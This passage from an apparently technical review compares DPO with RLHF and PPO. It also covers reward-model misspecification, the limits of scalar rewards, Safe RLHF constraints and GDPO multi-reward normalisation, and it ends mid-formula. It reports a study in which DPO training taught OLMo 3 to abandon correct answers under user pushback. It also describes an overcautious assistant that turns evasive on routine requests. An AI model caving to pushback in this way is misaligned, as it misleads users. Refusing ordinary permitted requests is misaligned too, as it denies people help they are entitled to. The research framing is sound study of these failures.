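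$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\big(1+(q_l/q_w)^{\beta}\big)\Big]$$

Here $q_w$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to it, and $q_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer.

The earlier example with two answers illustrates the cancellation. The reference policy gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards were 0 and 1, $\beta$ was 0.5, and the best policy gave them probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The first term of the reward formula is about −0.41 for the first answer and 0.59 for the second. Both values are 0.41 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards.

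DPO keeps only the policy and the reference policy in memory, so training with 7-billion-parameter models takes about 126 GB instead of 252 GB. The reference policy's probabilities for stored answers never change, so a developer can compute them in advance and then unload the reference policy.

If the derivation holds in practice, RLHF doesn't need separate stages for training a reward model and for reinforcement learning. Every policy defines a reward for which it is optimal, so fitting the policy to people's choices also fits that reward.

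The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF assumes this too, so it can't favour either method. The derivation also assumes that the networks can represent the right reward and the right policy, that the comparisons are plentiful and varied enough to determine the reward of every answer the policy might write, and that training finds the best solution. These assumptions can favour one method over the other.

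### Answers that nobody compared

A counterexample from 2024 needs only three possible answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, imagine a reference policy that gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which someone preferred the first answer to the second. If the trained policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

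$$\log\left(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, whatever $a$ is. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by some factor, and the third answer's old probability is zero.

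The example is extreme. A real language model gives every string some probability, and a reward model that has never seen the third answer may overrate it too. But RLHF and DPO restrain the policy differently. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the answers the policy writes during training, so it immediately penalises a drift towards the third answer. DPO evaluates the policy only on stored answers. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of such answers low.

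The same weakness appeared in a real model. The team started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on SafeRLHF, a public set of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. The share of safe answers rose from 41.6% to 55.4% with DPO and to 99.5% with PPO. When the team first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, so that its answers were more like those in the comparisons, DPO reached 71.8%.

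Iterative DPO did better still. The current policy generates several new answers to each prompt, a reward model selects a better and a worse one, DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. After four rounds, 99.9% of the answers were safe, but they scored well below PPO's on helpfulness. Online DPO works the same way but draws new pairs continually instead of in large rounds. Both variants bring back the sampling that DPO removed, and usually the reward model too.

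The widest gap between PPO and DPO was in competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems in the CodeContests benchmark after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. PPO's reward came directly from running the programs on test cases, so the result doesn't show how well PPO would have done with a learned reward model.

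PPO also needed a lot of tuning to outperform DPO. On another programming benchmark, a first attempt with small batches cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled advantages and a slowly updated reference policy eventually raised it to 44.4%. A developer without time for this tuning could reasonably have preferred DPO.

### A lower loss with the wrong preference

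DPO can also fail on answers that are in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.99, and training moves these to 0.10 and 0.90. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the model still writes the rejected answer nine times out of ten.

The loss falls because it measures improvement over the reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the policies in this position, better than the reference policy but still on the wrong side of even odds, the "undesirable solution space". They trace the problem to the formula for RLHF's optimum, which for a single pair becomes

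$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the reward gap can't offset this, and even RLHF's optimal policy favours the rejected answer. In the example, the first term on the right is −4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy favours the preferred answer only if the reward gap exceeds 0.46, which requires that at least 61% of people would choose that answer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the required share is 91%.

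Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when RLHF's optimal policy favours the preferred answer in every pair. Otherwise, they argue, the two methods have different optima, because RLHF stops at its compromise while DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the preferred answer.

This theorem is weaker than it looks, because the divergence comes mostly from having too few labels. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling indefinitely on every pair, including those that meet the condition. A reward model fitted to one label per pair also tends to keep widening the gap between its scores for the two answers. If many people labelled each pair and split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, some would choose each answer, and the average DPO loss would reach its minimum at RLHF's optimum, whether or not that optimum prefers the better answer.

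Even so, a falling DPO loss does not prove that the model has come to favour the better answers. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a common dataset violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The reference policy's log odds had a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20. Much of this spread probably reflects length. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a long preferred answer can look unlikely even if the model has no real bias against it.

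The spread still affects training because DPO's updates weaken as the policy improves on the reference. For a pair that starts one standard deviation below even odds, the update's strength falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the policy reaches even odds.

To test how much the reference policy's quality matters, the team degraded it by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. They then compared DPO with their own variant, which requires a wider margin on each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons after adjustment for length, and the variant won 24% to 28%. With the original reference policy, DPO won 25.1% and the variant 26.6%. The two sets of figures come from different judges, so only the gaps between the methods are comparable, but those gaps suggest that DPO depends heavily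 on a decent reference policy.

### Networks that cannot fit the target

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters would give the right result. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins under each kind of misspecification, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training:

| Can the reward model fit the true reward? | Can the policy fit the true optimum? | Result |
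|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum and RLHF may fall short |
| No | No | Either may win, but they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

When only the policy is too weak, it has to make errors somewhere, and the two methods lead to different errors. RLHF picks the policy whose own answers get the highest reward after the KL penalty. DPO picks the policy whose implied rewards best match the comparisons, so it may fit pairs of bad answers better but be less accurate on good ones. Online DPO doesn't always close the gap between them, but in the tied case in the last row it can beat both methods, because fresh samples concentrate its limited capacity on answers the policy generates.

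Shi and colleagues use the table to interpret conflicting experiments. For example, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO, but Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that test was small and briefly trained.

They also argue that policies are more prone to misspecification than reward models of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy generates the answer one token at a time, so its probability for each token must reflect how good the possible continuations are. This is more complicated to learn, even when the underlying reward is simple.

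When data is limited, DPO can need many more comparisons than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. The reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and DPO's in proportion to $d/n$. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, DPO needs about eleven times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

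That result requires an idealised estimator that uses the fact that few features matter and searches for the right ones. The guarantee for a version that is practical to compute is too weak to establish an advantage over DPO. The experiments are more persuasive, though they used only GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by a DPO policy, particularly when data was scarce. When the team weakened the reward model or the policy by freezing some of its layers, the better-performing method changed as the theory predicted.

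### The same data with and without a reward model

Most comparisons between DPO and RLHF change several things at once, such as the optimizer, the amount of training and the size of the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) held these constant.

They began by proving that there should be no difference. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the reward model can express, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ the set of rewards that policies of the chosen kind imply. Then, with perfect optimization,

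$$\mathcal{R}=\mathcal{R}(\Pi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}=\hat\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Fitting a reward model means searching $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. DPO searches $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ by the same criterion. If the two sets are identical, both searches find the same reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward recovers the policy DPO already found. When the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the networks can represent the best policy overall.

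Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Using that same reward model to label new answers from the policy doesn't add any information about those preferences either.

The experiment used the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, the policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, except that the reward model had one extra layer to produce a score. Both trained on the same set of about 92,900 comparisons. One group of policies then trained with ordinary offline DPO. In the other group, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom summaries. Both groups used the same optimizer, optimizer settings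 and number of training steps.

GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the policies that had used a reward model won more often. The gap stayed at around 10 to 12 percentage points as the team varied the amount of training data. A reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons, and it helped more than a second pass of DPO did. The ranking was the same when the team scored the policies on the objective they had been trained for, without an AI judge.

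The policies in this experiment generated their new answers in one large batch, and none was trained with PPO. The experiment isolates the value of a separate reward model combined with some new answers. It gives no reason to prefer PPO over simpler ways of using that reward model.

### Why a detour might help

Swamy and colleagues then considered other researchers' explanations. Some credit the fresh answers themselves, but the labels on those answers contained no new human judgment, and nobody had explained how they could help without it. Others blame DPO's poor control over its distance from the reference policy. That may contribute, but both groups here used the same penalty, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap.

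When the team nearly tripled the number of prompts on which the policy wrote new answers, the win rate hardly changed. This suggests that fresh answers don't help simply by making the search easier without adding information, as extra digits do in a Sudoku that already has only one solution. If they did, more of them should have helped more.

Another suggestion is that reward models can use a wider variety of data than policies can. The team built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o chose the preferred ones. A reward model trained on this dataset still improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO.

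Reward models also turned out to generalize better to unfamiliar answers, but this didn't explain why the separate reward model was already more accurate than the policy on held-out comparisons between familiar kinds of answers. Both had the same starting point and training data, so something about the task itself had to be easier.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can recognise a good route by knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn in every cell. On this account, training a reward model finds a fairly simple rule that explains people's choices, and the policy then only has to search among the behaviours that are best under some simple rule. DPO searches among all behaviours, so with limited data it is more likely to settle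 on a bad one. The theorem is compatible with this explanation because it covers only which solutions the two networks could represent, not how many comparisons they need to find them.

If this is right, a small reward model should do nearly as well as a large one. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one brought no visible gain.

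If this account is right, the advantage should also disappear where judging is no easier than writing. When the team limited summaries to two words, the gain from a reward model shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference text. A model needs to know the reference text to judge by this standard, and a model that knew it could write it out. The reward model brought no gain in this test.

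Both results have another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave a policy little room to move away from the data, so Xu and colleagues' account also predicts a smaller gap. A reward model that can't memorise thousands of reference texts may simply be bad at judging text by ROUGE-L. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals. Nearly all their evidence comes from one task, short summaries of Reddit posts, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and an AI judge in place of people. They expect the gap to be wider on long tasks that require planning, but they didn't test any.

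### Keeping one part and dropping the other

A later experiment, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), found the same gap on different data. It used the HH-RLHF conversations, relabelled by a larger reward model in place of human judges. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate preference model also identified the better of two newly generated answers more accurately than the preferences implied by a DPO policy did.

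Zhang and colleagues then kept the preference model but did not use fresh answers. The preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer in the stored pairs, and the policy learns from these estimates alongside the original labels. A narrow win might count as 0.6 instead of 1, so the policy doesn't treat every choice as unanimous. They report that this method matched iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

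*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the fresh answers and dropping the reward model. The paper first compares DPO with a GRPO pipeline that uses a learned reward model, again on HH-RLHF, tracking quality against the KL divergence from the reference policy. Close to the reference policy, DPO won more often than GRPO at the same divergence, which the paper attributes to DPO learning directly from human choices instead of from a reward model's estimates. At larger divergences, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even as it kept getting better at telling which of two stored answers people had preferred. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the range tested.

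This pattern fits the three-answer counterexample, since the stored comparisons can provide very little information about a policy whose outputs no longer resemble them. It also means that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to when to stop DPO training. But this is only one comparison of DPO and GRPO on one dataset, and the GRPO run might also have declined if it had gone further, as Gao and colleagues' policies did.

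He and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss. The policy writes new answers and scores them with the reward implied by its own probabilities. The term has a small weight so that the human comparisons remain the main influence. They report better results than DPO, PPO and GRPO. If this holds up, it counts against the view that a separate reward model is essential, because the method relies on the policy's implied reward, which Swamy and colleagues found to be less accurate.

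The teams that invented the two methods also tested them, and other researchers have had little time to check the results. Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that developers can drop either the reward model or the fresh answers with little loss of quality, and that quality suffers mainly when they drop both, as plain DPO does.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Plain DPO can also teach a model a behavior that no single comparison contains. The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, published its training data and intermediate versions. This allowed Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, to test the 7-billion-parameter model after each training stage. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "That's wrong!"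 The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Later reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

The comparisons contained no examples of a model giving in to pushback. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of roughly 260,000. The cause was how the developers had produced the pairs. In almost half of them, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. This is an easy way to get pairs in which one answer is usually better, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback.

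DPO's implied reward is a ratio of probabilities. When the large model's answers are labelled as preferred to the small model's, the reward that best explains the labels is the ratio between the probabilities the two models give to an answer. Training on these labels moves the policy towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including habits that cannot be seen in any single answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of caving in was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' own rates of caving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the result.

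Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while simply imitating the preferred answers produced less than half the increase. DPO doesn't always raise the rate, though. In Tülu 3, where an AI judge chose between answers from many different models, the rate fell slightly during the DPO stage. The rate more than doubled when the team replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models.

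Blank and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model on the same pairs. A reward model would probably have learned much the same difference between the two Qwen models, so the result is a reason to be careful about where comparisons come from, but only weak evidence for going back to RLHF.

### What recent open models use

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This sequence leaves out the learned reward model but keeps reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the result. For qualities that no program can check, both models are trained on stored preference pairs. Rufus-Air is instead trained on a reward model's scores for its own newly generated answers, and Mellum 2 has no preference training.

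## What one score can and cannot say about an answer

Preference training assumes that a single number can represent how good an answer is, whether the method is PPO, DPO or GRPO. This assumption can fail even with only one judge who makes no mistakes, because an answer has several qualities and the judge may have no settled way of weighing them against each other.

### When preferences fit on one scale

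In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a number, called utility, can represent a person's preferences. Their theorem concerns preferences between gambles. This suits RLHF, because a policy is a gamble over answers and training maximizes its average reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions, or axioms:

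| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | "I can't say whether tact or frankness is better here" |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on tone, C beats A on brevity |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better | A limit on average harm, which a very safe third option can help to meet |
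| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a dangerous answer, however small |

If all four hold, and only then, there is a utility $u$ that ranks every gamble by its average:

$$A\succsim B\iff u(A)\ge u(B),\qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i\,y_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(y_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $y_i$, and $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite list of answers, and the other two axioms justify averaging.

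Annotators choose between finished answers, and the reward model infers how much better one answer is from how often they choose it, but these are different quantities. Suppose annotators reject an answer with a glaring typo 95% of the time and an answer with a subtly wrong drug dose 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 2.9 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose, although the dose matters far more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much better an answer is, for instance by asking how much they would pay for it, and reports that models trained on such feedback earned higher preference ratings.

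### Whether people meet the conditions

People's choices rarely fit a utility function exactly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets with partly unknown odds. Only 20 people made choices that fit any utility function exactly, and nobody's choices fit expected utility exactly. But many came fairly close. For 29% of the people, shrinking the budgets by less than a tenth would have removed every conflict with expected utility.

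Cyclic preferences would be the most damaging failure, because no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would need the preferred answer in each pair to score 0.85 higher than the other, but the three differences must add up to zero around the cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward model captures none of the judge's preferences.

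Researchers disagree about how often people really hold cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) concludes that much of the data from more than 20 studies is consistent with transitive preferences. A person whose ranking changes from moment to moment can make choices that form a cycle, even if each ranking is transitive. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (2008) looked for cycles that two theories predicted and found that very few people repeated them. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of 2,223 sets of three comparisons between motives formed a cycle. When the same people ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a true order, 2.6% of the sets formed a cycle, so part of the 8% is ordinary error.

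By contrast, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate noise from preference in two datasets, and attributed a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations to real cycles in preference.

These experiments did not involve long written answers, which differ in more ways than gambles do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The UltraFeedback dataset rates answers on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from those ratings by switching the criterion from one pair to the next. This shows that the ratings can produce cycles, but not that any judge switches criteria in this way. A model that scores pairs directly could represent a cycle, though *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points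 out that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of candidate answers. It would still have to pick an answer when every candidate loses to another.

Incomparability is harder to detect, because a forced choice produces a label whether or not the judge had a preference. One sign of it is that people trade off two qualities differently depending on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of 104 people picked a particular option when asked to choose directly. Another 170 people had to fill in the value that would make the two options equally good, and only 12% gave a figure that implied the same choice. If people had a fixed rate for trading one quality against the other, the two methods should have given similar results.

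Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, describes the theorem's assumptions as "routinely violated in practice". People do routinely violate the assumption of perfect consistency, but the evidence on cycles suggests that a single scale is often a tolerable approximation of one person's ordering. Unsettled trade-offs are a bigger problem. How much of one quality a labeller would give up for another can depend on the labelling question, yet the reward model learns the resulting trade-off as if it were fixed.

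### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues prove which conditions this "reward hypothesis" needs, but they neither confirm nor refute it. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough. If it may depend only on the latest step, a fifth axiom must also hold. Roughly, it requires that adding the same first step to two histories can only rescale the preference between them by a fixed factor. The standard RLHF reward model takes the whole prompt and answer as input, so it does not need the fifth axiom.

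Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing between stating a goal and how people behave in pursuing it. A person can have coherent goals and still choose badly. This defence is weaker for RLHF, because the reward model learns the goal only from people's choices.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to the argument by David Silver and colleagues that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. It argues that a weighted sum of several objectives cannot reach every sensible compromise, and that some orderings cannot be expressed as a scalar. Its example is a lexicographic order, which compares options on one quality, such as safety, and considers the next only to break ties. The paper also argues that a learner with separate rewards can prepare for goals it does not yet have, while one that has only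 observed the total lacks the information to do so.

The point about lexicographic orders is correct, but it matters less when answers get whole-number grades. If annotators rate safety and helpfulness in whole numbers from 0 to 9, then ten times the safety grade plus the helpfulness grade gives a single score that ranks answers by safety first, then helpfulness. No single score can do this when grades are continuous, or when it must also rank gambles in which even a tiny chance of harm outweighs any benefit.

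Bowling and colleagues' theorem is compatible with most of this. It proves that a suitable number exists when the axioms hold, but not that the number is a weighted sum or that anyone knows how to find it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers who write down a scalar reward rule out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values, and should at least be aware of this.

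### How an annotator's choice merges qualities

In the original pipeline, the annotator picks the better answer overall, and the reward model learns the weighting of helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and style implied by many such picks. Nobody specifies that weighting explicitly. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticise Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants for leaving crowdworkers to interpret both words as they saw fit.

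Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most plainly over dangerous requests. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Too much weight on harmlessness makes an assistant less helpful with harmless requests. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of an assistant that becomes evasive when asked how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. They also observe that picking the less harmful of two answers can mean rewarding a harmful one. A score learned only from comparisons has no natural zero, so it can't show whether an answer is acceptable.

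### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

Developers who measure qualities separately have to combine them, and the usual way is to add them up with weights. Suppose three answers have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, with weight $w$ on helpfulness | Minimum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 |
| Useless | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 0 |
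| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer, which scores 0.45 whatever the weight, never gets the highest score, even though neither of the others beats it on both qualities. An answer that no alternative beats in this way is called Pareto optimal, and these answers form the Pareto front. Weighted sums miss the points where the front bends inwards. If the balanced answer scored 0.55 on each quality, it would get the highest score for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

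Other scoring rules do rank the balanced answer highest. Scoring each answer by the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores gives 0, 0 and 0.45. Another rule gives an answer its helpfulness score if its harmlessness is at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise, which produces −1, 0 and 0.45. Both rules still assign one number per answer, so the example is evidence against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general. An ordinary reward model is not a weighted sum either, and it can learn to score balanced answers highest if annotators consistently prefer them.

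Whether the balanced answer should rank first depends on whether quality is averaged over many answers or judged one answer at a time. A policy that gives the reckless answer half the time and the useless one the other half averages 0.5 on both qualities, which is better than the balanced answer's 0.45. If only long-run averages matter, the balanced answer should not rank first, and under the weighted sum it never does. But each person who asks for help gets one answer, which under that policy is either dangerous or useless. To protect them, the minimum or the constraint has to apply to each answer separately.

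*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used small simulated environments to test rules that combine several rewards into one score. Weighted sums had trouble finding solutions where the Pareto front bends inwards. Chebyshev scalarisation, which penalises the largest shortfall from an ideal point, found several of these solutions but not the whole front. An algorithm that kept the rewards separate during learning found most of the front.

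### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the weighted sum with a constraint. Their annotators ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks trained a cost model $C$, whose scores are positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The safety marks thus supply the zero point that comparisons lack. Training then solves

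$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

where the developers choose $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. In practice the policy trains on $R-\lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from several of the same researchers, also provides direct evidence that the two qualities are different, since its helpfulness score had no significant correlation with whether an answer was safe.

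Dai and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, three rounds of this training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Some of this improvement must come from new data, since from the second round the researchers attacked the model to find its weaknesses and added the successful prompts to the training data.

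A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the constraint. The team trained policies on $R-\nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. High and low values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the middle values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive method, with GPT-4 as the judge. But seven values cover such a wide range only coarsely, so part of the adaptive method's advantage may come from finding a good weight automatically.

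The constraint also applies only to the average cost, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) emphasises. Suppose three answers have rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and costs of 1, 0 and −1, and $d$ is 0. Always giving the second answer is safe and yields a reward of 4. Alternating between the first and third yields an average reward of 5 at an average cost of 0, so the optimal policy gives the harmful first answer half the time and offsets it with refusals. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer but settled for the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the trained model is not guaranteed to meet even the average limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee.

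Bowling and colleagues use constraints of this kind to show how a goal can break the independence axiom. By itself, the first answer is worse than the second because it violates the limit. If each is mixed half and half with the third, both mixtures satisfy the limit, and the one containing the harmful answer is better because it earns 5 while the other earns 2. No fixed reward can reproduce this reversal. At $\lambda=5$ the harmful answer and the refusal tie, so every mixture of the two scores the same, and only continually adjusting $\lambda$ can keep the policy near half and half.

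### Scoring many attributes

Other reward models score more than two qualities. ArmoRM (2024) was trained on 569,000 samples with ratings on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, although each sample has ratings for only some of them. A component called a gate combines the attribute scores into one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same data to train a model that generates many possible sets of attribute scores for an answer, because people can reasonably judge it in different ways. The model matched or beat ArmoRM on standard tests. For RLHF, Wang and colleagues average the scores across both the generated sets and the attributes, which again leaves one number.

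A developer can inspect the attribute scores to see why an answer scored badly, and can change how the scores are combined without collecting new labels. During training, though, the policy receives only the combined score, so two answers with the same total get the same reward even if their attribute scores differ.

### Several rewards at once

The same loss occurs when the individual rewards are exact. Current models often train on several automatic rewards, such as correctness, length and format, and the usual method adds them up and applies GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy writes two answers to a prompt and each answer is scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other totals 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, for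 a total of 2, the advantages are the same. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that once the rewards have been summed, the update does not depend on which rewards made up the total.

GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that wins on both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41. Liu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested it on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the results were:

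| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods made the model much more concise but somewhat less accurate, because brevity is easier to learn than mathematics. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 did little about this, and changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked much better. This rule, like the minimum, still produces a single score, but no weighted sum can reproduce it.

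Normalisation has its own risks. Rufus-Air's web-search agent did better without division by the standard deviation, but on a tool-calling task, GRPO never learned the required format without it. GDPO normalises each reward by its own standard deviation, so it could amplify noise in every reward if the rewards came from an inconsistent judge; Liu and colleagues tested it on rewards computed by a program. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses a related fault in GRPO's division, in which large rewards that rise and fall together can leave a smaller one with little influence. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training, motivated by the observation that a correctness reward levelled off while the format reward was still changing.

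Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method that learned anything, while the other two qualities improved. They explain this with a formula for the change in one reward, $r_m$, after a small training step of size $\eta$ on the combined score $s$:

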